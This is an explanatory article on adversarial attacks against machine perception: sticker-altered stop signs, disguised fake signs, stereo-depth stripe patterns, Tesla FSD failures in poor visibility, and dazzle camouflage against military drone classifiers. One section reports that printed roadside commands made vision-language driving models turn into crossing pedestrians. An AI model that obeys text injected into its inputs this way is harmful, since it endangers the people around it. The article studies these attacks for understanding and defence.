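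| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the style of graffiti | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The American classifier read the unaltered sign correctly every time. When it misread the altered sign, the wrong answer sometimes scored only slightly higher than the right one. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The method also worked on other objects. A single sticker made a standard photograph classifier label a microwave oven as a phone in nine of ten pictures.

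Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand so that the sign always filled it in the same way. When they cropped at random instead, the stickers made the American classifier report the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. The classifiers still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign may be almost as dangerous as mistaking it for a speed limit.

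### From a cropped picture to a car

A car's camera provides an uncropped picture, so a program called a detector first has to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that altered signs fool these detectors, drawing on data that Eykholt's team had shared. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector without cropping.

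The detector and classifier are models, meaning trained programs that give an answer for one picture. A car's sign-reading system also includes the camera, the rules for combining answers from successive pictures, and whatever the car does with the result, such as showing a symbol on the dashboard or braking. An attack can therefore fool the model without affecting the system as a whole.

Press reports often applied results from experimental classifiers directly to real cars. *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (Morris, 2017) called the stickers a "troubling preview" of how such cars could be led into dangerous mistakes, although the team had built both classifiers for the experiment. In a 2020 test on an actual car, the security company McAfee got a Tesla to misread an altered sign. According to Fortune (2020), the trick worked only if the driver switched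 on an assistance function and the car met the sign in a certain order. A newer camera system from Mobileye, a supplier to carmakers, did not have the same weakness.

Many researchers still test sign attacks and defences on laboratory models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed altered signs printed on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attached patches made by Eykholt's method to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with the paper's defence. The patches had been computed against other models, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the defence. The farthest photograph was taken from only 4.6 metres, which a car at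 30 mph covers in about a third of a second.

### Thirty tests on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested whole sign-recognition systems in cars that people can buy. Ningfei Wang led the study as a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine. His team tested four car models, whose makers they did not name, against published attacks that hide a sign from the software. They ran each of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle three times.

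The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, two different attacks fooled the stop-sign reader of one car in every run. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

Three runs are too few to judge a single combination. An attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time. The 84 failed runs together are stronger evidence, because if every run had even a 5% chance of success, 84 straight failures would happen only about 1% of the time. But an average over cars can be misleading. One car was fooled in every run, so two known attacks reliably defeat its stop-sign reader, at least under the conditions of the test.

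The tests covered a narrow set of conditions, with the team driving at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. The software therefore had about six times as many chances to notice the sign, so the tests may have made hiding a sign look harder than it is on a normal road. The researchers also could not inspect the cars' software and had to work out how it behaved from the outside.

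UC Irvine (2025) announced the study in more alarming terms. It said stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles, mentioned Tesla's cars and Waymo's driverless taxis, and warned that such weaknesses could become a matter of life and death. It also stressed that the stickers are cheap to make, but they had no effect in most of the team's tests.

### One sighting is enough

The researchers identified a possible cause, which they call spatial memorization. Three of the four cars stored a sign once their software had recognised it, and kept treating it as present even if later pictures no longer showed it. The designers presumably wanted this because a passing lorry can block the view of a sign that still applies.

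Memory makes signs hard to hide, because the attack has to work at every moment of the approach. If it works at each moment with probability p, and the n moments are independent, then

chance of hiding the sign throughout = pⁿ

An attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there needs only one success. If each moment brings a probability q of a false sighting,

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

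At 30 mph, a car that examines ten pictures a second gets roughly 20 moments to read a sign over the last 30 metres. Over 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A faking attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attack's success rate against the model can therefore be very different from its success rate against the whole system. The study's own formulas use two to five moments, which makes the effect milder. With five, the hiding attack succeeds 59% of the time and the faking attack 41%.

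Eykholt and colleagues had assumed a different rule, in which the car takes a majority vote over the pictures. The same hiding attack would almost never fail under that rule. A designer could also choose a rule in between, in which the car stores a sign only after several sightings. The table gives the results for 20 independent moments.

| Sightings needed before the car stores the sign | Hiding succeeds (90% per moment) | Faking succeeds (10% per moment) |
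|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |
| 11 (a majority) | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The two figures in each row add up to 100% because the software detects a sign in 10% of the pictures in both cases, so it cannot tell a real sign that is nearly hidden from a fake that hardly works. Requiring more sightings, like raising a threshold, reduces false signs but increases missed ones. To reduce both, the designer has to improve the model. If the software recognised an attacked real sign in half the pictures and a fake in only 5%, a rule of four sightings would limit successful hiding to about 0.1% and successful faking to about 1.6%.

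Successive pictures from a moving car look much alike, so they aren't independent. If all 20 gave the same answer, hiding a sign would succeed 90% of the time and faking one 10%, as for a single picture. The rates for real cars must lie between these and the top row of the table. An attack also often works better from some distances than from others. Someone hiding a sign is limited by the distance at which the attack is weakest, while someone faking one can rely on the distance at which it is strongest.

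Memory doesn't fully explain the results. The study calls it only "one potential major factor", and the car without memory was never fooled, while the car that failed every time had it. Poor transfer probably also contributed, because the attacks were built against research models rather than the software in these cars.

### Fake signs that people overlook

The calculation predicts that faking should work better than hiding on real cars, but Wang's team had tested only hiding on them. Ma and colleagues (2025), including Wang and another of the Irvine researchers, tested faking on two production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertising logos or street art to people but that sign-reading software takes for signs. An attacker could put such a picture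 on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

The researchers drove each car past the pictures ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, while someone in the back seat watched the display. They moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the display showed the fake sign, either a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning of children crossing.

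The difference between this figure and the 6.67% for hiding agrees with the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the cars may have been different and the attack was newer and designed to transfer between detectors. Ma and colleagues found that an older faking method fooled the detector it was built for 98.6% of the time, and seven others between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time. Their own method averaged 82.7% across the same eight detectors, and it did as well on several of the others as on the one they had built it against.

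In outdoor tests with research models, a fake stop sign fooled the detector in 47.8% of pictures at night and 85.4% on a sunny day. Even a moderate success rate per picture can be enough, because a car that stores any sign it has recognised would almost certainly register the fake as it drove past, even at night.

The researchers had to use a simulator to test whether the car would act on a fake sign. The simulated car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the fakes made with three older methods. The older fakes fooled the detector, but mostly from close up, which left the car too little time to react. In the tests on production cars, an attack counted as a success if the sign appeared on the car's display, so the results don't show that either car would have braked.

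People and detectors seem to rely on different parts of a sign. When Ma and colleagues generated pictures of stop signs without the word "STOP", only 19% looked like stop signs to people, but the detector accepted 82% of them. Detectors depended more on shape and colour. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the team's final fakes contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for pictures of genuine ones. However, only 41% thought that the fake pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

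An attacker could steal a stop sign or hang a sack over it, and a better classifier would not prevent that. But this would endanger every driver at the junction, and someone would soon report it. Stickers and disguised fakes are worth the extra effort only to someone who wants to affect cars without alerting people. For now, most cars on sale have a driver who, if paying attention, can see the real sign and correct the mistake, so these attacks are less dangerous in them than in driverless cars.

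### Written commands at the roadside

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University found that the vision-language models used in some experimental driving systems may treat words on a printed sign as instructions. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* describes a test in which a car approached a junction and responded correctly to the traffic light and the pedestrians on the crossing. When a sign telling it to turn left came into view, the system directed the car to turn while people were still crossing. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of the driving tests.

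This mistake differs from those in the sticker experiments because, according to The Decoder, the model still recognised the pedestrians, vehicles and signals but acted on the written command instead. In another test, a drone searching for a police car followed a civilian vehicle with a sign bearing the name of the Santa Cruz police. This was closer to ordinary fraud than to an adversarial example, since the sign might have fooled a person too.

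The researchers used the general-purpose models GPT-4o and InternVL, in simulations and with a small robotic vehicle. MotorBox points out that production cars mostly use more specialised software, so the study doesn't show that cars now on sale are vulnerable. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. The risk would grow if carmakers gave general-purpose models more control over driving.

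### Stripes and the distance to the car in front

Cars also have to judge how far away things are, and this can go wrong even when the software recognises every object. Some cars and robots use a pair of cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly shifts. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length f, measured in pixels, then an object that shifts by d pixels is at a distance of

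Z = f · B / d

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres. The back of a car 20 metres ahead then shifts by 15 pixels between the two pictures. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both. If the back of the car carries vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, each stripe looks like its neighbours, and the software may match it with the wrong one. An error of one stripe would give a shift of 20 pixels, which puts the car at 15 metres, or 10 pixels, which puts it at 30.

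The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports tests on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, all of which had this weakness. In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The university's announcement gives no success rates. rusdtp.ru's *Как простой узор может обмануть систему беспилотного автомобиля*, a Russian summary of the work, adds that the software can remain highly confident in the wrong distance, in which case ignoring low-confidence estimates would not help.

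Simply repeating a texture may be a weak attack outside the laboratory. *DepthVanish* found that repeated textures which misled distance estimates in digital tests did poorly as printed patches. The patches worked much better once the textures were arranged in a regularly spaced grid. The patterns in the sticker experiments also had to be designed for the conditions in which a camera would see them.

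The Florida team tried to remove the cause of the error instead of training the models on more examples of bad patterns. For conventional algorithms, they wrote a check that recognises a repeated pattern and stops the software from choosing the wrong match. They also changed the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested the defences in simulations and on a real vehicle at the university's test site. Sara Rampazzi, who leads the work, considers the weakness a safety problem as well as a security one, because an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

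## Car cameras in glare, fog and dust

Low sun shining into a car's camera can accidentally spoil a distance estimate, just as a striped fence can. Drivers meet bad light and bad weather far more often than doctored signs. The best-documented case is the investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to supervise. Tesla began moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

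### Nine crashes and 3.2 million cars

In late November 2023, several cars crashed in blinding sun on an Arizona highway. Johna Story, 71, stepped out of her vehicle to help direct traffic, and a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit her at high speed and killed her, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Police did not charge the driver because the sun was in the driver's eyes, according to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case was settled on undisclosed terms.

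NHTSA opened its investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. The case then covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, in which one person died and another was injured.

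Tesla has software that is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see properly and alert the driver. The main finding of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is that, in the crashes reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it.

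By Tesla's estimate, the update would have made no difference to six of the nine crashes, and it might not have prevented the other three. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is looking at six more incidents that may be related. Judging how risky the system is requires both the crash count and the distance driven, which NHTSA has also requested.

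NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. Tesla asked for more time on eight, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and false slowdowns, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended their deadline from 12 August to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), a timeline published that autumn, still listed the March upgrade as the latest step in this investigation. As of early December 2026, the case appears to be still open, with no recall over poor visibility.

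### How fog removes the evidence

Fog scatters light. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and stray light from elsewhere arrives in its place, so the car fades into the grey around it. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d roughly as

contrast at distance d = contrast in clear air · e^(−βd)

where β measures how thick the fog is. If visibility means the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%, then β is about 3 divided by the visibility. Suppose visibility is 100 metres, and a dark car differs from its background by 100 brightness levels in clear air. In the fog it differs by 22 levels at 50 metres, by 5 at 100 metres and by only 1 at 150 metres, which is hard to tell from the camera's own noise. Airborne dust has a similar effect. Glare adds stray light across the picture, and pixels close to the sun reach their maximum value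 and record nothing about what is in front of it. As with the smudged postcode, more training can't bring the evidence back.

Better hardware can prevent some of this loss. When NHTSA closed the first phase of the case, it noted Tesla's April 2025 statement that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network reads the sensor's raw counts instead of a picture processed for human eyes. That would keep detail that the processing would discard, but it would not recover detail lost because the sensor had reached its maximum. It would help little in fog, which reduces contrast before the light reaches the lens. Tesla has also said it changed the cameras on older cars.

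### A classifier that checks the cameras

When fog hides a car completely, an object detector outputs nothing for it. Detectors give confidence scores only to the objects they propose, so the missed car has no low score that could serve as a warning. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's answers, it found further crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

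Another program therefore has to decide from the whole picture whether the cameras still show enough of the road. This program is also a classifier, with the categories "can see" and "cannot see", and NHTSA treats it as one in its July letter. The agency asks for its true and false positives and negatives, its threshold, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. The request covers two versions of the software, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

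The visibility check also has a base-rate problem. Suppose visibility is too poor in one minute of driving out of 200, and the check catches 90% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, it gives 90 correct alarms and 199 false ones. The driver gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes and may learn to ignore the alarms. If the car also brakes on a false alarm, the car behind may hit it.

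Carmakers therefore have a reason to make these checks less sensitive or less intrusive. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what testing Tesla did of drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. Tesla may have softened the alert because of false alarms, but its reasons are not public.

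### When a classifier should decline

When a car's cameras cannot see, the car can abstain by handing over to the driver or slowing down. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the two standard measures of how well abstention works. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Risk is the average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate if every error counts the same. Abstaining more often lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

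The usual rule for when to decline comes from Chow, who published it in 1970. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost c. If p is the probability of the most likely category, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline whenever

p ≤ 1 − c

The example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the penalty for refusing to answer at 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the classifier answers only when the probability of the most likely category is above 0.8. With two categories, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the classifier should always answer if the penalty for refusing is more than half the penalty for an error.

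*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a method that assigns a penalty to each refusal, and two alternatives for designers who can't choose that penalty. They can set a maximum error rate and have the classifier answer as many inputs as possible within it, or set a minimum share of inputs to answer and keep errors as low as possible.

When a car declines to classify what it sees and hands control to the driver, the risk varies from moment to moment. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this with a penalty for declining, c(x), that can differ for every input x. Handing over carries little risk on an empty road with an alert driver. At 65 mph, though, a car covers 29 metres a second, and if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 104 metres to stop. If the car hands over 40 metres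 before a stationary vehicle, the driver has no time even to touch the brake, so declining is about as harmful as an error. The late alerts that NHTSA describes are of this kind.

The driver, who is the fallback, may also fail for the same reason as the classifier. In Arizona the sun was in the driver's eyes as well as in front of the car. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are paying attention. People often wear sunglasses in low sun, but Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

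NHTSA's letter quotes posts in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency has asked whether such statements imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes them will probably be slower to take over.

### When confidence stops being informative

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures and makes 80 errors, and the operator sets aside the 100 pictures with the lowest confidence. If confidence is a good guide, many of the errors, say 50, are among those 100, and 30 remain. If fog has made confidence uninformative, the 100 pictures are in effect a random sample, so they contain about 8 errors and about 72 remain.

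| Case | Pictures answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Set aside 100, confidence informative | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Set aside 100, confidence uninformative | 900 | about 72 | 8.0% |
| Set aside 100 in thick fog that causes 300 errors, confidence uninformative | 900 | about 270 | 30.0% |

In the second row, setting the pictures aside avoids 50 errors but results in 100 refusals, which is worthwhile if a refusal is less than half as bad as an error. In the third row it avoids only 8 errors, so a refusal would have to be less than 8% as bad as an error.

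An operator normally sets a score threshold in advance rather than the number of pictures to set aside. If fog lowers the scores, the system declines most pictures, which is inconvenient but safe. If the scores stay high, it declines even fewer than 100 and lets the errors through.

Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability, which cannot be known exactly in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). Rough scores can still be useful if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. This can fail in unfamiliar conditions, because training never required the scores to be accurate there. For example, two robust classifiers confidently disagreed on pictures generated by Reznik and colleagues, and the University of Florida's repeated patterns could make software confident in a wrong distance.

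Neither result measures how often this happens in fog, because both teams chose inputs that cause errors. The Tesla crashes are more relevant, but they are also a selected sample, because a car whose check worked in time usually did not crash and so would not be in NHTSA's files. The full counts that the agency has requested would include both outcomes.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a classifier's confidence scores without assuming that they are true probabilities. The system returns a set of labels instead of one, and the method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

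It needs a collection of labelled pictures that played no part in training, say 999 of them. For each, the program computes

s = 1 − (the classifier's probability for the correct label)

which is large when the classifier did badly. It sorts the 999 values and takes the 950th smallest as a cutoff, q. For a new picture, it returns every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, its s is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the values are put in order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, and whenever it is, the correct label is in the set. This holds even for a terrible classifier, although its sets would be so large that they were useless.

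If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose the probabilities for a patch of road are 0.55 for "vehicle" and 0.42 for "clear". Both labels are then in the set, and the car has a reason to slow down. The car can carry on if the set has only one label.

The 95% guarantee holds only if the new picture comes from the same source as the old ones. More exactly, the pictures must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Driving from sunshine into a fog bank violates this condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the classifier then gives "clear" a score of 0.97 with a vehicle hidden in the fog, the set contains only "clear" and omits the vehicle.

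The guarantee is an average over all conditions, so including fog in the collection does not ensure that the system is reliable in fog. If 2% of the pictures show fog, the system can meet its 95% target with sets that contain the correct label 96.5% of the time in good weather and 20% of the time in fog. Engineers can compute a separate cutoff for fog, but the visibility check then has to detect when the car is in fog. A stricter guarantee takes more data. With a target of 99.99%, the method needs at least 9,999 labelled pictures before it can exclude any label, and for a separate fog cutoff all of them would have to show fog.

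### The dispute over radar and lidar

Other kinds of sensor could supply information that cameras lose. Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light, usually infrared. Its wavelength is much closer to that of visible light, so fog and dust scatter it much as they scatter the light a camera records. Lidar copes better than cameras with darkness and low sun because it supplies its own light. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, but it offers no measurements, and the claim is too generous for lidar in fog.

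Musk wrote in messages to the editor of Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, that Tesla's cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. His reasoning is presumably that ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but gives only a rough idea of an object's height and outline, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it. When the radar detects something and the cameras show an empty road, the software has to choose between them, and if it always follows the radar, the car will brake for bridges.

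Probability gives a way to settle such conflicts. If the two sensors' errors are independent, then

odds of an obstacle = odds beforehand × camera factor × radar factor

Each factor is the chance of the sensor's reading if there is an obstacle, divided by its chance if there isn't. The numbers here are invented but plausible. Before any reading, the odds of an obstacle are 1 to 1,000. In clear air the cameras miss an obstacle 1% of the time, so an empty picture has a factor of about 0.01. In thick fog they miss it 90% of the time, and the factor is 0.9. The radar gives an echo for 90% of obstacles and 5% of clear roads, so an echo has a factor of 18.

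| Situation, with no obstacle visible to the cameras | Odds of an obstacle |
|---|---|
| Clear air, radar echo | 1 to 5,600 |
| Fog, no radar fitted | 1 to 1,100 |
| Fog, radar echo | 1 to 62 |
| Fog that the visibility check has missed, radar echo | 1 to 5,600, as the software calculates them |

If hitting an obstacle is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the chance of an obstacle is above 1%. In clear air it should ignore the echo, so Musk is right that the radar adds little there. In fog the echo raises the chance to 1.6%, and the car should brake. Conflict between the sensors does harm only if the software weighs them badly, and weighing them well requires an accurate estimate of how reliable the cameras are. In the last row the software lacks that estimate and ignores a useful echo. A car with radar therefore still needs a good visibility check.

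Even without radar, a car that detects fog can slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. With the same braking and reaction time as before, a car that can see 50 metres ahead can travel at about 40 mph.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes Musk as writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla chose pure vision. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied at the time with examples of high-definition radar that did exist, and writes that Musk did not respond to that point. Lambert also says that Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing radar.

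The title of Lambert's article refers to an internal document that Tesla gave NHTSA earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records behind it. Lambert expects the document to show that radar detects hazards that cameras miss, but he had seen only its name. In its letter, NHTSA also asks how far away Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would be better evidence than the title of how much range the cameras lose, though a fair comparison would need the same figures for a car with radar.

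## Camouflage and decoys against military target recognition

Armies now use software to find vehicles, aircraft and people in images, and some recent camouflage seems designed to fool this software rather than human eyes. The best-known examples come from the war in Ukraine, but there is little public evidence of how well they work.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In June 2026, pictures spread of Russian military trucks covered in black and white stripes. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* identifies them as Ural and KAMAZ trucks, with stripes across the body panels, wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then using drones to attack Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*.

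Some of these drones are Hornets, American-made polystyrene aircraft that cost a reported $6,000 each. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the drone's software may flag possible targets, and the operator reportedly selects one for the drone to attack without further steering. One person could therefore oversee several drones at once.

The stripes resemble the "dazzle" patterns that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for Allied ships in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine commander to judge a ship's range, speed and heading. A drone operator can steer towards a truck without estimating any of these, so outside experts have inferred that the new stripes are meant for the drones' software. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector whose database contained nothing like them. Todd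 Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thinks they may work better than many people realise, because they make the trucks out-of-distribution.

A simplified linear classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose it was trained on pictures of ordinary Russian trucks and flags anything that scores above 3. The outline of a truck adds 2.0 to the score, forest-green paint adds 1.5, and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, adds 1.0. An ordinary truck scores 4.5. A striped truck with no visible Z scores only 2.0, so the classifier doesn't flag it. If the outline were worth 3.5, the classifier would flag the striped truck too. The effect of the paint depends on which features a classifier relies on, and outsiders don't know which ones the Hornet's classifier uses.

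Other experts doubt that the stripes help. Analysts cited by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN say that dazzle paint misled optical rangefinders, worked only for large ships at long distances, and makes practically no sense against machine vision, which operates on different principles. This is a good argument against relying on the naval precedent, but it doesn't show that the paint fails, since Humphreys' explanation doesn't involve rangefinders. A stronger objection is that many drones also carry thermal cameras, which record heat and may hardly register the paint. According to Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted by Vesti.bg, an operator with such a camera might not even notice the stripes.

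### What a test would have to measure

None of these reports gives a figure for how often drones miss striped trucks compared with plain ones. Published strike videos can't be used to work it out, because they show only the trucks that the drones found. Tochnyi's 130 strikes can't either, without a count of the trucks that drove past safely. Even a fair count could be misleading if the Russians first painted the trucks that used the most dangerous roads.

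The benefit of the stripes also depends on how much the operator sees without help. If the software flags a share a of the trucks and the operator would spot a share h unaided, and the two are independent, then

chance of finding a truck = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software flags 80% of plain trucks but only 40% of striped ones.

| Operator's attention | Plain truck found | Striped truck found |
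|---|---|---|
| Watches one drone closely and spots 90% unaided | 98% | 94% |
| Oversees several drones and spots 20% unaided | 84% | 52% |

The same loss of recognition saves many more trucks in the second row than in the first. Stripes may also make a truck easier for people to see, especially in open country. If they raised the share of trucks the operator finds unaided in the second row from 20% to 40%, the chance of finding a striped truck would be 64%.

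For now, the first row is probably more accurate. According to an article from The Economist that Infobae republished in Spanish in July 2026, human pilots still steer most combat drones, and the markings are unlikely to fool them. Ukraine aims to produce 10 million drones this year, so software will probably take over more of the searching. The article also describes dazzle paint on some Russian drones, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors.

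### Retraining and repainting

Engineers can restore recognition by adding pictures of striped trucks to the training data. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the pattern and engineers would have to start again, as happens with spammers and spam filters. A truck with a swirling pattern appeared soon after the first zebra stripes.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative that develops military technology, declined to give RFE/RL any specifics. Its spokesman said only that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. According to The Economist, Brave1 also said that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 has an interest in saying so, and the claim can't be checked against published data.

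The side with the drones may have the easier task, at least against paint, because Russia has to repaint its trucks one by one, while Ukraine can copy a single retrained model to every drone that accepts the update. If engineers keep the old pictures in the training set, old patterns should not become useful again the way old words did in the spam contest simulated by Dalvi and colleagues. Engineers could also prepare for patterns nobody has painted yet by using software to cover the trucks in existing pictures with random designs, so that the classifier has to rely on the trucks' shape.

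### Military trucks and school buses

A classifier that ignores paint and relies on shape will also mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. De Cubber said of an algorithm trained to recognise military buses that "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses." The Hornets look for targets on roads that both soldiers and civilians use.

In an invented example, 10,000 vehicles use such a road and 500 of them are military. A narrow category, tied closely to the usual green trucks, catches 60% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 300 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, a precision of 76%. Engineers then broaden the category to cope with unusual paint. It now catches 90% of the military vehicles but wrongly flags 10% of the others, giving 450 correct flags and 950 wrong ones, so precision falls to 32%. A fall in precision is hard to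 avoid unless the engineers also find new evidence that separates military trucks from civilian ones.

Camouflage can endanger civilians even if it fails to protect any military trucks, because a targeting system that overreacts to it may mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. A spam filter that overreacts to a new trick blocks a newsletter, but a false positive here can kill a driver. De Cubber advises tightly constraining the list of things that a targeting system may recognise, even though it will then miss more disguised vehicles.

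### RAND's test with a Jeep

Before the stripes appeared, RAND, an American research organisation, had studied whether computed attacks would be practical in war. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which US forces search for a valuable enemy asset. Software examines camera pictures, radar images and intercepted communications, and people check only what the software flags. The enemy can hide the asset, which causes false negatives, or set out decoys, which cause false positives. The study dealt only with hiding and left decoys for later work.

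The first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. As with other transfer attacks, secrecy gave little protection. But these attackers could alter every pixel. In a real conflict, that would mean breaking into the other side's network, and an attacker with that access could do far more damage than misleading a classifier.

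In the second experiment, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground, all designed with full knowledge of the three detection models under test. When they added the patches digitally to images, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches did much less. At about 100 feet they could make a model treat the Jeep as two objects, and above that height the camera couldn't resolve the pattern well enough for it to have any effect.

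A surveillance aircraft may view its target from 25,000 feet up and far to one side. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out moving vehicles. They added that even an attack that worked on 99% of pictures would fail against video, because at 30 pictures a second the software would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. As with the road signs, though, successive pictures aren't independent, so the real gaps could be much longer.

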